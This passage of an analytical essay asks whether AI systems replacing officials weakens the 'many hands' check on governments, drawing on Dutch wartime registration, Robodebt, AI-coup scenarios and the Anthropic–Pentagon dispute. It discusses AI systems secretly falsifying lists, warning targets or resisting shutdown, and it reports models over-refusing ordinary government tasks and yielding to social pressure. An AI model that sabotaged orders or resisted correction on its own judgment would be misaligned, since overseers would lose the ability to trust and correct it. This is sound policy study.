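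## What changes when software does the official's work

Arendt argued that a political leader becomes helpless if enough people refuse to help. This assumes the leader needs their help. If software can check the forms, copy the addresses and send the summonses, a registry clerk who refuses withholds nothing his superiors need, and they may never have to ask him. Several recent works on AI treat the loss of this dependence as a danger in itself, even if the software does exactly what its owners intend.

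### Rulers' dependence on other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police. This need may give citizens more control over the state than elections do. Even a totalitarian government needs people to work in its security services, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during a coup. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue as a partial precedent for losing this check, because they depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

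AI could reduce a government's need for taxpayers, officials and soldiers at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would tempt governments because AI systems, if successfully controlled, do not take bribes, build up their own power or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Less corruption would be welcome almost anywhere, but the government would also lose the officials who might object to its orders.

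*Claude's Constitution*, which the American AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave, applies the same argument to illegitimate seizures of power. People who took power this way have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

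Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, examine the same danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They warn that a head of state could fill the army and the government with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody at an AI company could also build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then install.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that supplies its security forces. The historical cases suggest that this protects a small minority much less than everyone else. By the time Dutch clerks put tabs on the register cards, the Germans had already dismissed the Jewish officials, so almost nobody in the town halls and police stations the occupiers depended on belonged to the group under attack. If governments stopped needing most people's work, the majority could become similarly exposed.

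### Twenty officials and one model

A simplified example shows how replacing officials with software could change the effect of refusals. Suppose an order must pass through 20 officials, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance that at least one refuses.

If the government can replace anyone who refuses with somebody equally likely to comply, the order eventually goes through. The government needs about one replacement on average, so if each takes a week to find, refusals delay the order by about a week.

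Suppose instead that copies of one AI model fill all 20 posts. The model also has a 5 percent chance of refusing, but all the copies judge the order alike, so it passes 95 percent of the time and every post refuses it the rest of the time. Using four different models, each in five posts, gives a result in between.

| Who fills the 20 posts | Order passes unhindered | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
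| 20 officials | 36 percent | One or more posts refuse until the government replaces the people in them |
| Four models, five posts each | 81 percent | At least five posts refuse |
| One model | 95 percent | All 20 posts refuse |

All three arrangements average one refusal per order. When people hold the posts, refusals are frequent but scattered, and a government can work around them. When one model holds all 20 posts, refusals are rare but affect every post, so the government has to change the model to get around one. Once it has found a more compliant model or retrained the old one, it can fill all 20 posts at once.

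The assumption that the copies would agree is plausible. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects developers to build agents for different public tasks on a few models, so the agents' actions could be highly correlated. Anthropic likewise says Claude's decisions are more like policies than individual choices, because many people send it similar requests.

But copies in different jobs would be given different parts of the work. One might receive only a list of addresses to alphabetize, with no sign of what the list is for. A Dutch clerk had at least seen his Jewish colleagues lose their jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude often has limited context and cannot always check claims or consult trusted colleagues. A model that would refuse the order if given all of it might therefore carry out most of its steps.

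Officials' decisions are not fully independent either. Most of the Utrecht policemen who objected to arresting Jews gave in after their chief called them together, while most participants in one of Milgram's experiments stopped after seeing two others rebel. People can influence one another to obey or to refuse, so real officials fall somewhere between the first and last rows of the table.

### Why rare refusals might still matter

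Five percent is a generous estimate of how often officials refuse. Of the more than 200,000 Dutch officials who received the declaration of descent, fewer than ten refused to sign. At a rate of one in 20,000, an order that needed 20 officials would meet no refusal 99.9 percent of the time. A single model that refused 5 percent of such orders would then be a better safeguard than the 20 officials it replaced.

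The occupiers of the Netherlands needed the help of thousands of people and got it with little difficulty, which is a serious problem for the "many hands" argument.

However, counting only open refusals misses the quieter ways officials hindered persecution. A policeman in Amsterdam could warn a family and report that nobody was at home. In Paris, some officers let people go during the round-up of July 1942. The Brussels police were more reluctant than Antwerp's to help with round-ups. Some Dutch detectives in Utrecht saved lives by releasing people for money.

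A week's delay would have made little difference to a registration that took months, but warning a family a few hours before a raid mattered far more. Officials could give such a warning though they usually couldn't have stopped the order. Software that sent out the tasks and recorded the results would remove many of these opportunities to help, even if people still made the arrests.

Replacing officials would also remove some of the harm they added on their own initiative. A program that only copied the answers would have left the orphan Hans's form alone. But designers can build excessive diligence into software. On the Xinjiang platform, for example, a missing electricity meter number could bring a resident under suspicion.

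Nobody can calculate whether officials saved more lives by obstructing orders than were lost through their zeal. There is more evidence of zeal than of obstruction in the Dutch registries, but more evidence of obstruction among the police who had to make the arrests. The case for keeping humans involved is therefore stronger for arrests than for record-keeping, although the records made the arrests easier.

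### From caseworkers to system designers

Automation began moving decisions away from individual officials long before today's AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how large public agencies once relied on "street-level" officials, who dealt with individual clients and had considerable discretion. In some areas these officials have vanished, and system analysts and software designers have become the key actors because they decide in advance how the program will treat everyone who meets a given description.

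Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extend the analysis to organisations that use data science to decide where and how to intervene. These organisations once employed many people to judge cases individually.

Under such a system the government still needs some people, but far fewer. If an order required three engineers to change a program, and each had a 5 percent chance of refusing, all three would comply 86 percent of the time. The government could also find three loyal engineers much more easily than loyal staff for a thousand town halls. But any one of the three could hold up the order for the whole country, which no Dutch clerk could do.

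Australia's Robodebt scheme is a peacetime example of software doing officials' work. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly understated their income. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

This method fails when a person's income varies. For example, a worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the program treats her as having hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. She then has to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

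Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. At its height, the automated scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

People inside the government did object. A royal commission reported in 2023 that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that the averaging did not comply with the law. Cabinet approved the scheme in 2015 based on a proposal that omitted this advice. Early in 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department that the scheme was claiming money people did not owe. It continued for almost three more years. If officers had calculated every debt by hand, Taylor and like-minded colleagues could at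 least have slowed the work by declining to do it, but the software could produce notices without their agreement.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters (an early estimate was 26,000). Officials could reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 they used a program that scored applications for risk and selected some for checking. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the program's use of nationality was discriminatory.

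In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits department, wrote a memo saying that the department had acted unlawfully in a group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Software played a smaller part in this affair than in Robodebt. Officials still reviewed the selected applications, and the harsh all-or-nothing recovery came from how they and the courts interpreted the law. Human review did not protect the parents, because the officials usually applied the same all-or-nothing rule.

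Neither scheme was a persecution on the scale of the earlier cases. Both governments wanted to recover money, not to expel, intern or kill a group of people. The schemes still did severe harm. Two mothers told the Australian royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. Courts, journalists and members of parliament eventually helped to stop both schemes, and Jews under German occupation could not have hoped for such help. These cases therefore support a narrower conclusion, that an internal warning can be correct, come from the right person and still achieve nothing for years.

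### Government use of AI agents in 2026

An AI agent pursues a task through many steps with little supervision, whereas the Robodebt program applied one fixed calculation. Governments have announced more uses for AI in drafting and sorting than in deciding individual cases. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning something similar. Some American federal judges use AI to research and draft opinions. Kolt treats agents that choose which laws to enforce, and against whom, as a future possibility.

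In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the most advanced AI systems had not yet transformed the work of the US executive branch. They mention the technology's limits and bureaucratic inertia as possible reasons, and they expect governments to keep adopting AI more slowly than companies do.

However, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that federal uses of generative AI, which produces text and other content, rose ninefold in one year. That figure does not show how many of these uses affect decisions about individuals, because a tool that summarises a memo and one that recommends a deportation could each count as one use. Although AI agents are arriving slowly, conventional programs already decide some cases without an official.

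### Presidential control of the bureaucracy

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the US Justice Department, argues that AI could give the president much closer control over federal employees. There are nearly 3 million of them, and one person cannot know what they are all doing. Career officials can act slowly on an instruction, misinterpret it or quietly resist it, and some never learn what the president wants. He thinks these practical obstacles have limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

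His proposed mechanism begins with a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would run memos and recommendations through it to check them against the president's priorities. The model could also supply an opinion on matters the president had never considered, such as a wetlands permit. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model where he disagreed.

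No government is known to have built such a system, but Rozenshtein cites an early step towards it. In January 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, used Meta's AI model Llama 2 to classify the replies. It later used AI to judge from employees' descriptions of their week whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein thinks the same technology could assess loyalty or dissent. He adds that Meta could not refuse this use, because it had released the model for others to run themselves.

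He also describes how an agency could lose its discretion while keeping its staff. A president could order a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and generates an enforcement action for each. Immigration officers would still make the arrests, but they would no longer choose which cases to pursue. Congress set many penalties assuming that officials would ignore minor violations, so enforcing every rule could make the law much harsher than Congress intended.

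Rozenshtein told Executive Functions, a publication on presidential power, that he was talking about AI of the next three to five years. That timing is uncertain, and his scheme may work less well than he expects. A model's guess about the president's opinion is not the president's decision, and checking a few samples could miss serious errors in the rest. Officials might still obey the guess if departing from it made them look disloyal.

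The democratic argument for this kind of control is that voters choose the president, while career officials who delay his policies answer to no electorate. Weber defended officials' obedience on similar grounds. Rozenshtein sets out the argument but rejects it, because he thinks professional independence and expert dissent may help prevent tyranny. O'Keefe and colleagues see benefits in helping a president carry out his programme, and disagree among themselves about how much of the government's work AI should do.

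They worry more specifically about unlawful orders. American law protects federal employees from punishment if they refuse to break the law, and those who break it may face prosecution under a later president. Employees also have their own moral and political commitments. By default, an AI system would have none of these reasons to refuse. The government would also want a system that kept its secrets, so the AI would not leak evidence of abuse to the press, the way people leaked evidence of the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

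## Whether an AI system should refuse a government's order

How readily an AI system refuses an order depends largely on how its developer trained it, so developers have to decide which government orders their systems should carry out. They have four broad options.

The simplest is a system that obeys any authorised order. It may object, like Weber's official, but it then complies.

A second design is an AI that obeys only lawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and several co-authors, proposes this for high-stakes settings such as government. The AI agents would be loyal to the people they work for but would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

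Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector and decline a task it considers seriously wrong, even a lawful one, but Claude must do so openly. It may raise concerns or suggest an alternative, but it must not lie, secretly do bad work, or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic ranks this support for human oversight above Claude's other ethical principles because training is imperfect and could leave a model with harmful values. It adds that accepting oversight does not mean "blind obedience".

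The last design, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants, acts on its own judgment. It could refuse an order, falsify a list, warn the people on it or keep running after somebody tried to switch it off.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, falls between law-following and conscientious objection. The December 2025 version forbids models to act illegally. It also states that nobody should use them for crimes against humanity, persecution or mass surveillance. This goes further than requiring them to follow the law, since persecution can be legal where it happens. But the spec tells models not to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing.

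Both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models and says that some specialised ones do not fully fit it. This matters because governments may buy specialised models.

### The four designs and the Dutch orders

Suppose each system had done the Dutch officials' work and known what they knew at the time.

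| Order | Obeys any authorised order | Obeys any lawful order | Refuses openly | Acts on its own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a general register that includes religion | Complies | Complies | Complies | Probably complies |
| Issue identity cards | Complies | Complies | Probably complies | Probably complies |
| Collect officials' declarations of descent | Complies | Depends on which law it follows | Might refuse | Might refuse or lose the forms |
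| Register Jews and tab their cards | Complies | Depends on which law it follows | Should refuse | Might refuse or falsify the cards |
| List Jewish residents' addresses | Complies | Depends on which law it follows | Should refuse | Might refuse or falsify the list |
| Send summonses for deportation | Complies | Refuses if it puts the Hague Regulations first | Should refuse | Might refuse or warn people |

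An obedient AI system would keep carrying out government orders without ever stopping. In the occupied Netherlands, its developer would have had to decide whether it should obey Seyss-Inquart or the Dutch cabinet in London, and the secretaries-general could not agree on that. In practice, whoever controlled the computers would probably have given the orders.

A law-following system's response would depend on which laws it put first. Under the occupier's decrees, every step was lawful and failing to register was a crime. A system that put the Hague Regulations above those decrees would have had clear grounds to refuse the deportations, but weaker grounds to refuse the registration, which the secretaries-general thought an occupier could impose. It might therefore have refused only when ordered to prepare the summonses. By then the lists existed, and a typist could have used them to address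 the envelopes.

Telling an AI system to ignore any law made by an occupier would not have helped in the United States in 1943, when the Census Bureau lawfully gave the Treasury the names of Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C. A system that otherwise followed the law would also have handed over the names.

The objector could have stopped earlier, because the recent ban on appointing Jewish officials was a reason to ask what the declarations of descent were for. The registration order of January 1941 openly singled people out by ancestry, so an AI system that saw the whole order should have refused it.

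Hardly any AI system would have refused to keep the general register, because it had many ordinary uses. A system that refused to keep any records of religion or ethnicity would also obstruct work against discrimination. At this stage, an objection might have been more useful than a refusal. In 1938, a system could have asked why the register needed to record religion, since leaving it out would have made little difference to the government.

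A system acting on its own judgment might have saved the most people, but only if its judgment was good. Lentz also used his own judgment, which shows that independent judgment can do harm.

### The case for obedience

Models make mistakes about which tasks are harmful. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Intelligence agencies ordinarily handle threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, but Claude also refused some government requests involving these materials, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

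Most refusals by even an accurate model would be mistakes, because few government tasks serve persecution. Suppose a model handles a million tasks, ten of which serve a persecution. It recognises nine of the ten and wrongly refuses one harmless task in a thousand. It refuses about 1,009 tasks in total, and about 1,000 of those refusals are mistakes. Because copies of a model share its errors, the same kind of applicant might be wrongly turned away in every office in the country.

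Voters can remove a government whose policies they dislike, but they didn't elect an AI model or the company that trained it and can't vote either out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The objection holds even if that supplier has good values, because the next supplier may not have them.

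A system prepared to override governments is also dangerous. It must decide that a government has lost its right to be obeyed, and somebody could talk it into that conclusion, as the leader of a coup would certainly try to do. If the system also resisted shutdown, nobody could correct its mistake.

Together these arguments make a strong case against a system that acts on its own judgment, but a weaker one against a system that refuses openly, because people can still decide what happens next. In the example, officials could review the 1,009 refusals and do the harmless tasks themselves. That would be a nuisance, but if the system had secretly spoiled those tasks, about a thousand innocent people would have wrong records and nobody would know which ones.

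Every copy of a model also shares the same policy, so if the model always obeys, its copies will carry out a wrong order everywhere. Like AI systems, officials are not elected, yet American law protects them when they refuse to break the law. Refusing to take part in a policy doesn't give an official the power to choose a different one.

A mistaken refusal is usually easier to repair than mistaken obedience. If a system wrongly refuses to compile a list of residents, the town can still compile it later, but no one can bring back people who were killed with the help of such a list. Some tasks are different, since a refusal in the middle of a missile attack could lead to deaths. Governments therefore have a fair claim to know in advance what a system will refuse.

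Open refusal by an AI system also becomes harder to defend as governments rely on the system for more of their work. If one model did all the work and no trained staff remained, its refusal would come close to a veto. A government can avoid this by keeping trained staff and other AI suppliers, but that also makes refusals easier to get around.

### The cost of forbidding sabotage

People now admire some officials, such as Carmille, for apparently sabotaging their orders in secret. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude refuse orders as a conscientious objector, but not sabotage them. Claude could decline to take part in a raid, but could not falsely report that a family was out. The constitution also rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. If somebody steals the model, it should stop helping and become passive, still without deceiving or sabotaging anyone. If an occupier seized it, for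 instance, it should refuse to compile lists of people but not supply false ones.

This is a serious drawback, because the rule forbids the quiet warnings and false reports that could help victims even when an order was certain to go ahead.

The main reason an AI should not secretly sabotage orders, even when sabotage could protect people, is that overseers cannot tell a good saboteur from a bad one. Carmille's case is still disputed. A developer whose model faked its work would face the same uncertainty, but about a model running in thousands of offices at once. Anthropic also reports that training a model in one narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how it understands itself, so a model trained to deceive occupiers might become more likely to deceive other people too.

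As long as nobody can verify a model's values, these seem sufficient reasons to forbid sabotage by AI systems. But they are also reasons to trust AI systems less than people, and so to keep people in the jobs where a quiet warning can save someone.

### How models respond to pressure

Rules for how a model should treat a bad order matter less if the model gives way when a superior insists. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested this with twelve configurations of models from four families, each playing a senior associate auditing a manufacturer's accounts. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team's estimate was between $1.9 million and $2 million.

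The model first gave its own estimate. Someone then said the figure was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. This person was the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer. In some versions, the partner or the client also hinted at a benefit to the model's career.

The models changed their estimates under pressure from the partner, the colleague and the outside reviewer, but in most configurations not under pressure from the client. Human auditors in earlier experiments were also more willing to approve a misstated balance when a superior told them to. The career hints made the models less likely to change their estimates, and the models described the hints as a threat to their independence.

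The models resisted pressure from clients and inducements, which auditing rules explicitly warn about. A registry system might similarly refuse a bribe but give in to a department head who simply repeated himself. However, a partner's challenge is a legitimate part of an audit, and revising an estimate harms nobody directly, so yielding to a partner is only weak evidence that a model would help to persecute people.

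Testing that directly is difficult because models were trained on text about the famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) used Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. The prompts showed the model five scripted participants agreeing on the wrong answer before it gave its own. Some prompts described this as a routine group task, and others as a replication of Asch's experiment.

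OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in 120 trials of the routine version. When the prompt named Asch, it followed the group 83.3 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for people. It sometimes gave the right answer and then overrode it to agree with the others. When strings of symbols replaced the lines, the rate in the version that named Asch fell to 39.2 percent. Two of Meta's Llama models conformed less than 1 percent of the time in all these conditions.

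The result for gpt-oss-120B may reflect what the model had learned about Asch's experiment, or a cue from the name, more than a general tendency to follow a group. A replication of Milgram's experiment would have the same problem. A model that recognised it might refuse because it had learned the moral of the story, or continue because it had learned what most participants did. Bose also cites research in which models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the prompts as unreal. A better test of the Dutch orders would use an invented country and an unfamiliar minority, and would spread the work over many dull tasks.

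In another test, Bose asked the same model to divide points between two groups formed by a coin toss, and it often refused. Adding one sentence that described the model as either agreeable or disagreeable sharply reduced the refusals. An agency that writes its own instructions for a model could unintentionally make the model less likely to refuse.

### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

The largest public dispute over these questions began with a two-year contract, worth up to $200 million, that the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) gave Anthropic in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The department's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects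 and attacks targets without human involvement.

These two limits were promises by the customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the department used Claude. The dispute was therefore mainly about a company refusing consent, and only partly about a model declining tasks.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it wanted to. His point about surveillance is also a problem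 for law-following AI, since a practice can be lawful only because no legislature has considered it yet.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to the court's undisputed facts, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* describes as traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. Or he might treat the company as essential to national security, rather than a danger to it, and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

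Amodei replied that military decisions belonged to the department but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, accusing Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated the company a risk under two statutes.

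Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March but left the department free to stop using Claude and use other suppliers (Lin, 2026). In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with the supply of military technology during a war.

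On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a proper chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government relied instead on its distrust of a company that had criticised it in the press.

The Washington court, applying a more broadly worded statute, reached the opposite result on 25 September and upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. Judge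 Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority's practical concern was reasonable, because a commander needs to know whether software will work during an operation. But its reading of the statute largely removes the legal difference between open refusal and sabotage. A supplier that announces its limits gives the customer time to plan around them. If the law treats announced and hidden limits as the same kind of risk, it gives suppliers less reason to be open.

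Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November it had not announced a decision. The department could still exclude Claude from its own work and from work its contractors did for it, but the September ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

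### Refusal by one supplier

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. By June 2026 the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent reported in September that the move away from Anthropic was nearly complete (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

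A government needs only one willing supplier. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 percent of the time. The government can also choose suppliers that are likely to comply. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a clause allowing "any lawful use", so a company that insists on limits loses the work to one that doesn't. Dutch burgomasters had a similar worry, that if they resigned, someone more compliant would replace them.

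Still, the department could not replace Claude immediately. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A delay of several months could matter a great deal to people trying to escape persecution, if the government had no staff or older software to do the work in the meantime.

The refusal also made the dispute public. The court published details of private emails and meetings, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A Dutch clerk with doubts about the registration had no such example to follow. But other suppliers saw how much refusal could cost. Anthropic told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It was rich enough to fight the case and still list its shares in November at a value of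 almost $2 trillion, but a smaller company might have given in.

One supplier's refusal is more likely to delay a policy than to stop it. A law against mass surveillance would bind every supplier and answer the objection that nobody elected the companies or their models. But the same legislature could repeal the law in a crisis, which is when a refusal based on conscience would matter most.
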